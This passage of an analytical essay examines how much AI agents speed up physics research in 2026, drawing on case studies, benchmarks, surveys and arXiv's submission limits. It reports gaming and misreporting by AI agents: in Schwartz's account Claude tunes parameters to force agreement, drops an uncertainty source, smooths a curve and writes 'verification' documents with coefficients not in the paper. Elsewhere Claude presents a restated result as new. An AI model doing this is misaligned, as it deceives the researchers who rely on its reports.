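Even if he delegated all 100 hours, he would still spend 33 hours checking, so the project could go at most three times faster.

The hours counted must also be ones he would have worked without the agent. If an agent draws 40 versions of a plot for someone who would have drawn two by hand, counting the other 38 would inflate the agent's share of the work.

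The share of tasks an agent does can be very different from the share of working hours it saves. Suppose a 100-hour project consists of 18 small tasks that take two hours each and two hard ones that take 32 hours each. An agent that does all the small ones has done 90% of the tasks but only 36 hours of the work. The project goes about 1.6 times faster, even if nobody needs to check the agent's work.

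Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, by OpenAI's count, its agents could complete without human help 46% of the tasks in its own AI research that take two to four hours. The agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A researcher who mostly watched training runs could therefore truthfully report a much higher percentage than a colleague who wrote inference code.

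Value is the hardest to divide between the physicist and the agent. A paper is worth very little unless it has both a question worth asking and a correct answer, so it makes no sense to credit 10% of its value to the question and 90% to the answer. It is more useful to ask what the physicist and the agent would each have achieved without the other.

### Cases from early 2026

Kipping's integral, which ChatGPT solved after Mathematica had failed, cost almost nothing to check, but it was only one task.

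Alyssa Goodman, at the Center for Astrophysics, had a bigger success with ChatGPT. She wanted to know how the spiral arms of a distant galaxy were moving, but the spin and geometry of our own Galaxy had left other patterns in her data. According to Sokol, her group had tried for years to separate those patterns from the arms' motion and failed. ChatGPT did it in a few minutes, and the group began planning several papers on what Goodman called the best map of such motions ever made, "by a factor of 100".

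That is the most valuable of the early cases because it got a stalled project moving. The hours it saved are harder to estimate, since Goodman's group presumably didn't spend all those years on the problem. She also contributed a lot herself. She had the data, knew which unwanted patterns were in them, and could recognise a sensible answer. Sokol doesn't say how the group checked the result.

Cecilia Garraffo wanted an exact formula for the shape of spacetime around a rotating black hole in Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity. Physicists study this theory as an alternative to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which they know is incomplete. Garraffo had already trained a neural network to find an approximate numerical solution, but it couldn't turn that into a formula. She then tried the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT, which failed "miserably", she told Sokol.

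The failure isn't damning in itself. Physicists had general relativity in 1915 but didn't find the equivalent formula until 1963, and the theory Garraffo chose may have no neat formula. More worryingly, Claude then said it had an interesting result and wrote an impressive-looking paper that restated existing ideas in a complicated way. Garraffo had to read the paper to find this out. When an agent fails like this, the physicist has lost hours on a worthless answer and still has all the original work to do.

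### Matthew Schwartz's paper with Claude

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the fullest account from this period of an agent working on a whole physics paper. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard theorist, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 during the last two weeks of December 2025. The physics paper corrects a prediction about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The correction applies near one value of the C-parameter, at a kink called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations produce nonsense.

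Schwartz picked a well-defined problem that he was confident he could solve himself. He allowed himself to type instructions and pass on other models' calculations, but not to edit files or paste in his own calculations. He first asked the leading models to write the paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. So he had Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each draw up a plan, merged the plans into a list of 102 tasks, and guided Claude through them.

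By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and drafted 20 pages. Within days the draft looked professional, with equations that seemed right and plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. For one graph, Schwartz had asked for a band showing uncertainty from three sources. Claude left one source out on the grounds that it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve. When he asked for proof that some formulas were consistent, Claude produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper.

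The worst error was in the starting formula, on which every later calculation depended. Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz also missed the error at first, because the formula looked natural, and then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Once he told Claude in a couple of sentences what to derive again, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations. Fixing this error was one small task among many, but the paper was worthless until someone found it.

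Schwartz also used models to check one another, as the professor at Princeton did. GPT solved an integral that Claude couldn't, and he took agreement among Claude, GPT and Gemini as a good sign. But in a few places all three missed the same terms, and none of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities. Shared mistakes like these make agreement between models weak evidence, and he doesn't say how often they occur.

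The paper came out on 5 January 2026, after 110 drafts, more than 51,000 messages and about 36 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Schwartz estimates he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising. He says Claude made his research ten times faster.

Schwartz thinks the paper would have taken him three to five months without AI, so finishing it in two weeks was six to eleven times faster. He and a graduate student would have needed a year or two, but that longer estimate mostly reflects the time a student takes to learn. The gain in working hours could be smaller. If he had given the project half of a 40-hour week for three to five months, he would have spent roughly 260 to 430 hours on it, which is four to nine times the 50 to 60 hours reported for the work with AI. Pattison (2026), in *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, adds that Schwartz did his own calculations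 to check Claude's without showing them to it. Neither account makes clear whether the 50 to 60 hours include these calculations.

Since he delegated nearly all of the work, those gains imply that supervising it took between a ninth and a quarter of the time he would have needed to do it himself, which is less than the third assumed in the table. But he is an authority on the subject and had picked a problem whose answer he could check. A less experienced physicist might have spent longer supervising, or might have published the smoothed curve.

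Schwartz wrote his account for Anthropic's website and is an enthusiast, but he reports Claude's failures in more detail than most critics do. By March 2026 he was doing "100% of my research with LLMs", by which he meant that models were involved in every project. He still wrote the papers and some of the code himself. The professor's 90% could have been a similarly loose figure, and nobody could calculate a gain in speed from it.

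The experiment may also have helped prompt the Princeton meeting. Schwartz writes that he visited the Institute in January and that "soon after they had an emergency meeting" about using language models. The timing fits the meeting Kipping described, and Schwartz's account is independent of Kipping's. But Schwartz doesn't say whether he attended or what anyone said there, so his account doesn't confirm the 90% figure.

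### Fifty unpublished problems

In the spring of 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. Raju and his colleagues then asked other physicists for similar problems, so that no model could have found the answers online (Kagan-Kans 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

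*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 problems. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but a specialist in a neighbouring area would need considerably longer. Contributors supplied the hardest problems they could, except any important enough to publish first. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that a physicist can solve them by applying known methods to a new case.

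One of them concerns the Page time, when the entropy of the radiation from a black hole stops growing. The black hole in the problem is in four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published calculation uses five dimensions. A physicist would have to find that paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them without failing at points where they become infinite, and read off the answer. Raju, who had co-written the paper, took about a day. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the formulas and used them without changing the number of dimensions, much as Claude had copied a formula from the wrong system in Schwartz's paper.

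The models improved while Raju's group was still collecting problems. In September he told a colloquium that the leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. When the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90%. The physicists gave it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, and it replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked and agreed in every case but one. After the corrections, Astra scored 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46. Astra also scored 46 without web access, so it had evidently memorised a great deal of the physics literature.

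The rise from nearly 90% to 98% means that four or five of the 50 human solutions contained errors. Specialists had made these errors on problems they chose themselves, so Astra was more accurate than the people who set the test. The real number of errors could be higher, because the experts rechecked their solutions only where Astra disagreed, and nobody would have noticed a mistake that a person and the model both made. Each agent attempted the set only once, so its score could shift by a few problems on a second attempt. Some contributors had used AI to work out their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked to the companies.

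None of this alters the main finding that by October 2026 an agent could do a day's expert calculation in almost any branch of theoretical physics for the price of a coffee. The only problem no model solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and it depended partly on a play on words. Kagan-Kans asked Raju whether he would make a harder version of the evaluation, and Raju said no. He thinks agents have roughly reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do. He said physicists could still ask agents about open research, but that wouldn't be an evaluation.

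Some of the best-known theorists now use agents for this sort of calculation. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, has agents running almost 24 hours a day. He sends Astra one of his old papers each day, and it finds something to criticise in nearly all of them. (OpenAI gives him an expensive subscription free of charge.)

Two of the physicists Kagan-Kans mentions work at the Institute. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026. He told Kagan-Kans that he uses them "to do some calculations, search the literature", and that physicists find them helpful for calculations that used to be too long. Neither is reported to have attended the January meeting, but their use of AI is on the record, unlike the professor's. Maldacena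 describes useful help with parts of the job, far less than 90% of it.

AI has changed mathematics even more than physics. Chandra and colleagues note that in 2026 AI agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and a long-standing conjecture about percolation, which concerns random connections on a grid. They know of no comparable breakthrough by an agent in theoretical physics. One likely reason is that the mathematical problems were already stated exactly, which made it clear when an agent had solved them. Many big questions in physics, such as what dark matter is, have not been stated that exactly.

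### Complete projects

Agents do much worse when they have to carry out a whole project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own research. Each task gives the agent roughly what a supervisor would tell a student at the start. The agent has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work, and hand in its numerical results and a paper. To pass, it must get all the numbers right and meet every requirement the physicist considered essential.

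Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 23%, although it had solved 98% of Raju's problems. Scores were rising fast, since Claude Opus 5, released in July, passed less than 10%. Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 46% of its attempts, but about two in five of those still failed because of the reasoning or the paper.

The physicists who set the tasks read all of Astra's attempts to see what had gone wrong. They found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition in 34% and weak use of the literature in 27%, and some attempts had several of these faults. Lack of knowledge was seldom the problem. Astra often checked its work with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check was bound to succeed. When debugging, it sometimes kept adjusting the wrong setting because it hadn't recognised the real cause.

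Bad decisions probably explain more of the gap between 98% and 23% than small errors in calculation do. The physicists who read the attempts mostly found bad decisions. Calculation errors alone could still account for the gap if they accumulated over a long project. The original projects took more than 8,000 hours altogether, or about 18 working days each. If a project consisted of 18 calculations like Raju's in a row, an agent that got each right 98% of the time would get them all right 70% of the time. At 92%, Astra's score without the web, it would get them all right 22% of the time, which is close to the actual result. But an agent that catches its own errors along the way would do better than this.

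The test is hard. Faults in the tasks or the grading caused nine of Astra's 168 attempts at a slightly lower effort setting to be wrongly marked as failures. No physicists attempted one another's projects under the same conditions, so nobody knows how humans would score. The physicists' own papers averaged 96% on the criteria for a good paper, but the physicists had written those criteria with their own research in mind. An agent that completes even a quarter of such projects in ten hours is remarkable, since the originals took about 270 days on average from start to finish.

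Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 45% of the tasks. That would be very useful to a physicist who could quickly pick out the good attempt. But the bad attempts also come with tidy papers, and the task authors had to read these carefully to find the faults.

By the autumn, the best agents could do roughly 90% of well-defined calculations, and probably more, but they could complete far less than 90% of whole projects alone. The professor's work in January fell between well-defined calculations and projects done by agents alone, since he supervised his agents and could rescue a project that was going wrong. His agents were also weaker than those of the autumn.

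### What scientists hand over in practice

The professor's use of AI was unusual at the time of the meeting. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), published that month, reports that, by OpenAI's figures, most scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculations.

Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more detailed study, which OpenAI published in November 2026. All three work for OpenAI, and the 1,819 scientists they studied had joined a programme that gives academics free access to ChatGPT, so the sample leaves out people who avoid AI. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study on a Chinese technology site, reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication another 27%. A program sorted the messages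 into categories and nobody at OpenAI read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but left no way to check the sorting by hand.

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. On the 100-hour project, someone would get that speedup by delegating 47 hours of work with no checking, or 71 hours if checking took a third as long. Delegating the professor's 90% with the same proportion of checking would make the work 2.5 times as fast. The surveyed scientists reported a smaller gain than that, even though they had signed up to use AI.

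The 1.9 figure is doubtful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey collected expectations and the scientists' own estimates, and didn't observe any acceleration. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s report on the study, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville as saying that people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse at it. METR's first trial is a good reason to take him seriously, because the programmers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. About 45% of those surveyed by OpenAI also said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value to them.

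Google's survey suggests a smaller gain. Its respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week, according to Codreanu and colleagues, and put most of that time back into research. Seven hours is 14% of a 50-hour week. The two surveys needn't conflict, because a scientist may do some tasks twice as fast but spend most of the week on others.

Scientists may also not be delegating the work where AI would be most valuable. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the main finding is that scientists use Claude most for work it already does well, and less for the problems they consider hardest. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, but it means that a share of hours or tasks will tend to exaggerate how much AI contributes to the results scientists care about most.

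### Choosing questions and judging ideas

Schwartz thinks agents lack taste rather than creativity. By taste he means a sense of which directions are likely to be fruitful. Chandra and colleagues agree. A theorist has to choose a question and turn it into a calculation before an agent can start on it, and if the calculation proves too hard, a good theorist finds an easier one that is just as interesting. They have found agents poor at making this kind of change. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person would find dull. They admit that this is only an impression and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

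*TASTE* (2026) measured something similar in AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of research proposals from that field and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

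With only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by five points in either direction. So 60% is only weak evidence that the best model had any judgement, and a score slightly under 50% doesn't show that Astra's judgement was worse than guessing. Models had become far better at calculation in the few months before the rerun, but the training that improved their problem-solving doesn't seem to have helped them recognise good proposals. The results may not carry over to physics, because AI safety is a young field in which experts often disagree about what matters, as the 77% suggests, while physicists have a longer record of which ideas worked out.

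Agents can replace some of this judgement by making ideas quick and cheap to test. Part of a theorist's taste is knowing which ideas will fail, which saves months of work. If an agent can try an idea in an evening for a few dollars, a physicist can be wrong more often without losing much time or money. Schwartz seems to work like this now. He usually has four or five projects running at once, and most of his ambitious ones fail. But trying an idea shows only whether it works. Somebody still has to decide whether the answer would be worth knowing, and the agents' dull suggestions make them hard to rely on for that.

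Scientists already ask AI for help choosing questions. About 68% of those in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. According to 智东西, they asked it to improve an existing idea in 36% of the messages about ideas, gave it a specific question to work on in 35%, and asked it to propose the question in 23%. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, worries that this use of ChatGPT could crowd research into the same fashionable topics. Liao told *Nature* that nobody yet knows how many of the model's ideas end up in papers. More than a quarter of the scientists also used ChatGPT to assess other people's manuscripts.

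In physics, a person usually still has the idea and an agent works it out. OpenAI's research news page, *Science*, has an example from 15 November 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea for a candidate definition of the Standard Model on a lattice into a detailed proof. The Standard Model is the theory of the known particles and forces, and a lattice is a grid of points standing in for continuous space and time. Such a proof could easily take most of the hours in a project, but it depends on someone having the idea first.

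### Experiment

Reasoning can't replace measurement. Schwartz gives the example of a living cell, whose contents an agent can't work out just by thinking. He expects people to keep doing much of the practical lab work for the foreseeable future, because a lot of it involves tasks like reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a stiff bolt by feel, and a robot hand that could do this would be difficult and expensive to build.

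A theorist such as the professor does none of this, so it was never part of his 90%. But his work depends on other people's measurements, which limit how much science speeds up when he works faster. Suppose an astronomer waits six months for telescope data and then needs 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to analyse them. An agent that makes the analysis ten times faster shortens the project by about 8%. Codreanu and colleagues found signs of this across the sciences, with respondents reporting that experiments and checking results increasingly held them up as computation got faster. The limit affects astronomers less when the observations already exist, and Goodman got her answer within minutes partly because she already had the data.

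## Whether scientists who hold back will be outcompeted

When people at the Princeton meeting raised objections to agents, the professor answered that the advantage was too great to give up. Kipping took this as a point about competition. In his comparison, AI companies are the serpent in the Garden of Eden, and a lab that refuses the fruit will fall behind a rival that eats it. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* calls the result an arms race. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

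1. Agents greatly increase the output of scientists who use them.
2. Posts and grants go to the scientists with the most output.
3. Other scientists will use agents.
4. So anyone who wants to stay in science has to use them too, whatever the objections.

### What users of AI gain

The largest study of the advantage is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in physics and five other sciences. The researchers trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the work used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project,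 compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

These figures have limited bearing on agents because most of the AI in the study is older machine learning, such as programs that sort images into classes. Few astronomers could build such a program in 2015, whereas anyone can now subscribe to Claude.

The study also can't show that AI caused the difference. Scientists in rich groups with plenty of data are more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot. If one AI paper is enough to make someone a user, prolific scientists would be more likely to count as users even if AI did nothing for them, which could add to the gap. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. If those papers were scattered at random, a scientist with five papers would have a 4% chance of having written at least one, and one with fifty would have a 31% chance. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and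 still found a gap, but they accept that they can't fully establish the cause.

One of the career results is even weaker. Junior scientists who used AI had a 45% chance of eventually leading a project, compared with about 40% for the others. But the difference passed a loose statistical test in only four of the six fields, and chance alone would pass that test a fifth of the time.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring an effect, because they followed the same people over time. They collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three websites, usually before a journal had reviewed them. They used a program to search the abstracts for word patterns typical of language models, and counted a scientist as an adopter from the first abstract that contained them. They then compared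 the change in adopters' output with the change for similar scientists who had not adopted.

Output rose by 36% on arXiv, the site that physicists and astronomers use, by 53% on a site for biology and by 60% on one for social science. The gains were larger for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% in biology. For scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, they ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% in social science. This pattern makes sense if the models mainly saved people the trouble of writing in English.

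Even this design leaves some doubt about cause, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have identified one. People post more abstracts in a productive year, so the program is more likely to flag their first one that year, and the good year would then look like a result of adopting. The program also misses people who edit the model's text heavily, so some of the supposed non-adopters were using models too, which likely makes the measured gain too small.

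If the arXiv figure is about right, someone who would have written three papers a year writes four. That helps in a competition for jobs, but it is much less than the threefold difference in the *Nature* study. The data stop in mid-2024, when scientists mostly used language models as writing aids. Agents that also do the analysis probably give a larger advantage, but nobody has measured it in a comparable study. The essay's figure of three or four papers a year instead of one describes heavy users, who may already have been productive.

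### Whether output wins posts and grants

Committees reward output. Sokol writes that astrophysicists have judged the quality of someone's work by how fast they publish and how much they are cited, and that this determines who gets the resources to do research at all. He also quotes Natalie Hogg, who thinks language models are forcing astronomers to admit how badly they judge their own work and one another's.

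But committees count papers partly because papers used to be hard to write. As writing them gets easier, a committee can learn less about a person from a long list of them. Something similar has already happened with good prose. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers in more complex language were more likely to get into a journal or conference if they were written without a model, but less likely if they were written with a model's help. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. So an old sign of quality became misleading within two years of ChatGPT's release, and the length of a publication list could become misleading too.

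That wouldn't necessarily make the competition fairer. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and referees who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may look at the author's reputation and university instead. Then a professor at the Institute could avoid using agents at little risk, while a postdoc at an obscure university could triple their output and gain little.

Hiring committees may also be slow to change. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, looked at business schools, where a well-known ranking counts faculty papers in 24 journals. According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*, the schools that had responded most strongly to the ranking in the past changed their behaviour most after ChatGPT's release. Researchers apparently keep writing to raise their paper counts as long as their employers track them.

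Competition for telescope time is closer to zero-sum than most, because AI can't increase the number of observing nights. The European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, tested how using ChatGPT affected astronomers' chances of getting time. Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals*, found that proposals adjusted with ChatGPT tended to get lower grades. Newer models would very likely do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that early adopters of AI will outcompete other scientists.

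### Whether the others will adopt

Of the 827 telescope users who replied to an ESO survey (Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat, 2025), between 20% and 30% used language models to prepare proposals, and about 3% used them to review other people's. Most respondents were therefore still competing for telescope time without them.

That majority has probably shrunk since. By February 2026, most submissions to *Organization Science* used AI in the writing to some degree, according to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026). At the Center for Astrophysics, the postdoc Rodrigo Córdova Rosado compared AI to a wave, telling Sokol that if you don't surf it, "it feels like you're gonna get drowned by it". The one graduate student who would talk to Sokol anonymously also used agents, and said fellow students were trying to be realistic about what their careers would involve. Even Rafael Martínez-Galarza, who would rather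 work with people, said pressure to produce more might push him towards a language model.

Some of this pressure comes from the prediction itself, because scientists adopt AI when they expect their rivals to, and each one who does makes the expectation more accurate. Senior scientists can add to the pressure. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* reports that Kipping probably wouldn't work with a student who refused on principle to use AI, which he compares to refusing to use the internet. A meeting at which an eminent professor urges his colleagues to start soon must have a similar effect.

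### Two groups and one grant

Even if all the premises are true, scientists as a group may end up worse off. Suppose two research groups compete for one grant and each has a 50% chance of getting it. If only one uses agents, its chance rises to 75% and the other's falls to 25%. If both use them, each has a 50% chance again. But using agents would also set a group back by the equivalent of 10 percentage points, including subscriptions, learning, and whatever the group loses by putting its objections aside.

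| | Group B holds back | Group B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Group A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 25, B 65 |
| Group A adopts | A 65, B 25 | A 40, B 40 |

Group A does better if it adopts, whether or not B does. If B holds back, A gets 65 by adopting and 50 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 40 by adopting and 25 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both adopt and get 40 each, although each would have got 50 if neither had adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

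The example also shows why "whatever the objections" is wrong. Adopting is worthwhile here because it adds 25 points and the drawbacks count for only 10. A group whose objections counted for more than 25 points would do better to hold back and accept the lower chance. The professor's answer amounted to saying that his own objections were small compared with his gain, which may not be true of other people. Scientists can also use an agent but give it much less access than he did.

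Funders could also change the numbers by reading only each applicant's three best papers. Using agents might then raise a group's chance from 50% to 55% instead of 75%, and neither group would give up 10 points for that gain.

So far we have counted only the grant, but research is also supposed to produce knowledge. Suppose each group that adopts also produces extra knowledge worth 8 points to each group. When both adopt, each gets 40 plus 16, or 56, which is better than the 50 they started with. They would break even if the knowledge were worth 5 points. If instead the extra work is worthless, and reading and refereeing each group's additional papers takes 3 points from each group, they both end at 34.

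The effects on people outside the two groups also matter. A medical charity might want both groups to adopt, even if that left them with 40, because patients would benefit. David Hogg points out that nobody urgently needs the results of astrophysics, so there is less reason to accept that loss in his field.

### Whether the extra work benefits everyone

Hao and colleagues are pessimistic about this. They used a program to map papers as points, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its most distant paper. This distance was typically 4.6% smaller for papers that used AI, so those papers covered a narrower range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.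 The researchers think AI draws scientists towards topics with abundant data.

This finding compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it doesn't prove that AI has narrowed science as a whole, though people sometimes cite it that way. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, which is too few to have narrowed science by very much. The worry is that science would narrow if most papers became like them. Language models may also affect research differently from older AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted language models cited newer and slightly less well-known work, and cited books more often.

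The protein program AlphaFold is an encouraging case because it broadened the field. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They have found no sign so far of a similar rise in early drug development.

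AlphaFold did so much good partly because its makers gave the predictions away. Rival laboratories could all use them, so nobody gained an edge just by having them. A private agent that drafts one group's papers is closer to the example of the two groups. The *Organization Science* editors fear that this is the more common use. Rediff quotes their conclusion that AI tools, combined with existing incentives, seem to be pushing the system towards "more rather than better research".

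### The flood of papers

Kipping expects a flood of papers, and the essay suggests ten to a hundred times as many as now, written by both heavy users of AI and members of the public with a chatbot. If every scientist wrote three or four papers instead of one, the total would at most quadruple, so most of the increase would have to come from newcomers.

So far the growth has been fast but much smaller. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a statement on arXiv's blog (Boboris, 2026), puts submissions to the site in September 2016 at 9,869. The September figure took eight years to double, to 20,569 in 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in 2026. At the rate of those last two years, it would reach ten times the 2024 level in about 2031. These totals include computer science, and submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years,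 so astronomy has probably grown more slowly.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 81% in early 2026 at journals that had been receiving fewer than 15 a quarter, but by only 20% at those receiving more than 1,500. The small journals tend to be the least selective, so many of the new papers may be weak, or new authors may be trying modest journals first. The historian Alex Csiszar told The Atlantic's *Science Is Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) that editors have complained about too many manuscripts since at least the early nineteenth century. They began sending papers to outside referees partly to handle the volume.

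Ethan Vishniac, who edits the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that the rise in submissions had made it harder to find referees. Submissions from established astronomers have since mostly levelled off, but those from outside the known community keep increasing. The journals have traditionally sent every author a personal reply, but some of the correspondence has become so "weird" that Vishniac suspects he is writing to AI agents. "The quantity of things of low quality can strangle the system," he said, and he sees no solution except "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping".

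If professional astronomers are no longer submitting more papers, as he says, competition between them isn't causing the current increase at his journals. The increase still adds to their work, because they referee the papers and have to keep up with the literature. The essay argues that AI summaries won't solve the reading problem, because a scientist needs to absorb a result and connect it with everything else they know.

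One case shows how hard the sorting can be. A 20-year-old working alone in Chennai, India, wrote in a blog post that a system he had built had conceived, carried out and written up a study of a distant radio source. One of the society's journals accepted the paper in March 2026. By his account, the journal later rejected it because he hadn't disclosed how he had used AI. The journal doesn't seem to have told him that the science was wrong. If his account is accurate, the paper got past a referee, and the journal acted only when it learned how he had made it.

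### How journals and arXiv have responded

AAS posted rules for authors on 9 September 2026, after members asked for clarity in a survey. It planned to start requiring a statement about AI use with every submission later in the autumn. Authors may have ChatGPT write the connecting sentences from an outline of their argument, provided they check the result. They may not paste in an introduction that nobody has read, even if they disclose it. Penalties go up to retraction and a ban on publishing in the society's journals.

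These rules would apply to the Chennai paper if a model wrote it without supervision. But they cover only the manuscript, not the use of AI to analyse data or write code. An astronomer can therefore have agents do a year's analysis in a week, write the paper by hand, and keep most of the competitive advantage.

The Open Journal of Astrophysics requires authors who use AI for any calculation, analysis or graph to explain how they tested it, according to telescoper, an astronomy blog. This takes time, which slightly reduces the gain from working fast, and the explanation gives referees something to check.

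In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit text from a language model without checking it. The evidence has to be beyond dispute, such as references to papers that don't exist. 404 Media quotes another of arXiv's examples, a leftover comment in which the model offers to make changes. After the ban, authors must get each paper accepted by a reputable journal or conference before posting it. The main criticism is in the title of a Times Higher Education article, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. The ban catches careless people, but anyone who deletes the model's comments and checks that the references exist will escape it.

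On 1 October arXiv went further and limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, since the September submissions had produced almost 9,000 support requests. Avasthi (2026) adds that nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once and that rejected papers count towards the total. The limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

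The limit of two papers a month will do little to slow the race between scientists. It allows 24 papers a year, at least six times what the essay's heavy users produce. The limit is aimed at people who submit far more, and it may not have stopped them either. Submissions reached another record of 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the limit, though, and submissions might have risen even more without it.

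Avasthi objects to the whole approach. She argues that people who work with agents can now get from a question to a result in days, but under the limit, how much science gets published depends on volunteer moderators' time. This is a good objection if most of the extra papers are sound, but somebody has to read them to find out, and arXiv's moderators have limited time. The editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* that journals should stop adjusting peer review to cope with AI and design a new system from scratch, which would take a large collective effort.

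### What scientists would owe the AI companies

The professor paid hundreds of dollars a month for his subscriptions. At $300 a month, that is $3,600 a year, which a professor can afford but many graduate students can't. Competition may therefore favour people who already have money, unless universities pay for everybody's subscriptions.

Over lunch during Kipping's visit, people worried that AI companies would keep prices low until scientists had lost the skills to work without agents, and then, in two or three years, charge thousands of dollars a month.

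In the example of the two groups, once both have adopted agents, each ends with 50 points minus the cost. A group that gave up its agents would have only a 25% chance, so it will keep paying as long as the cost stays below 25 points. A company could therefore raise the cost from 10 points to nearly 25 without losing either customer. If the groups had also forgotten how to work by hand, so that giving up agents would leave them with a 10% chance, the cost could rise to almost 40 points.

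That calculation assumes a single seller. Several companies now compete, and scientists can download some models and run them on their own machines, which limits what anyone can charge. Prices for individual tasks have also been low. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved the physics problems for less than $3 each. For prices to jump to thousands of dollars a month, the companies would have to stop undercutting one another, which is possible, but there is no sign of it yet.

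The other fear at lunch was that companies might claim a share of the intellectual property, perhaps 10%, 20% or even 50% of any patent that came from a special research subscription. The essay acknowledges that this was speculation. Such a clause would cost astrophysicists little, because they rarely patent anything, but it would matter a great deal to a laboratory developing drugs with public money, because part of what taxpayers had paid for would go to the AI company.

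### Access for outsiders

Some of the new competitors are people who used to be shut out of science. For years, viewers of Kipping's channel have written to him with ideas they couldn't carry out themselves, and a $20-a-month subscription now lets some of them do the work. The gains Kusumegi and colleagues found for scientists in Asia are probably the best evidence of wider access, because those scientists were already trained and were losing time to a foreign language.

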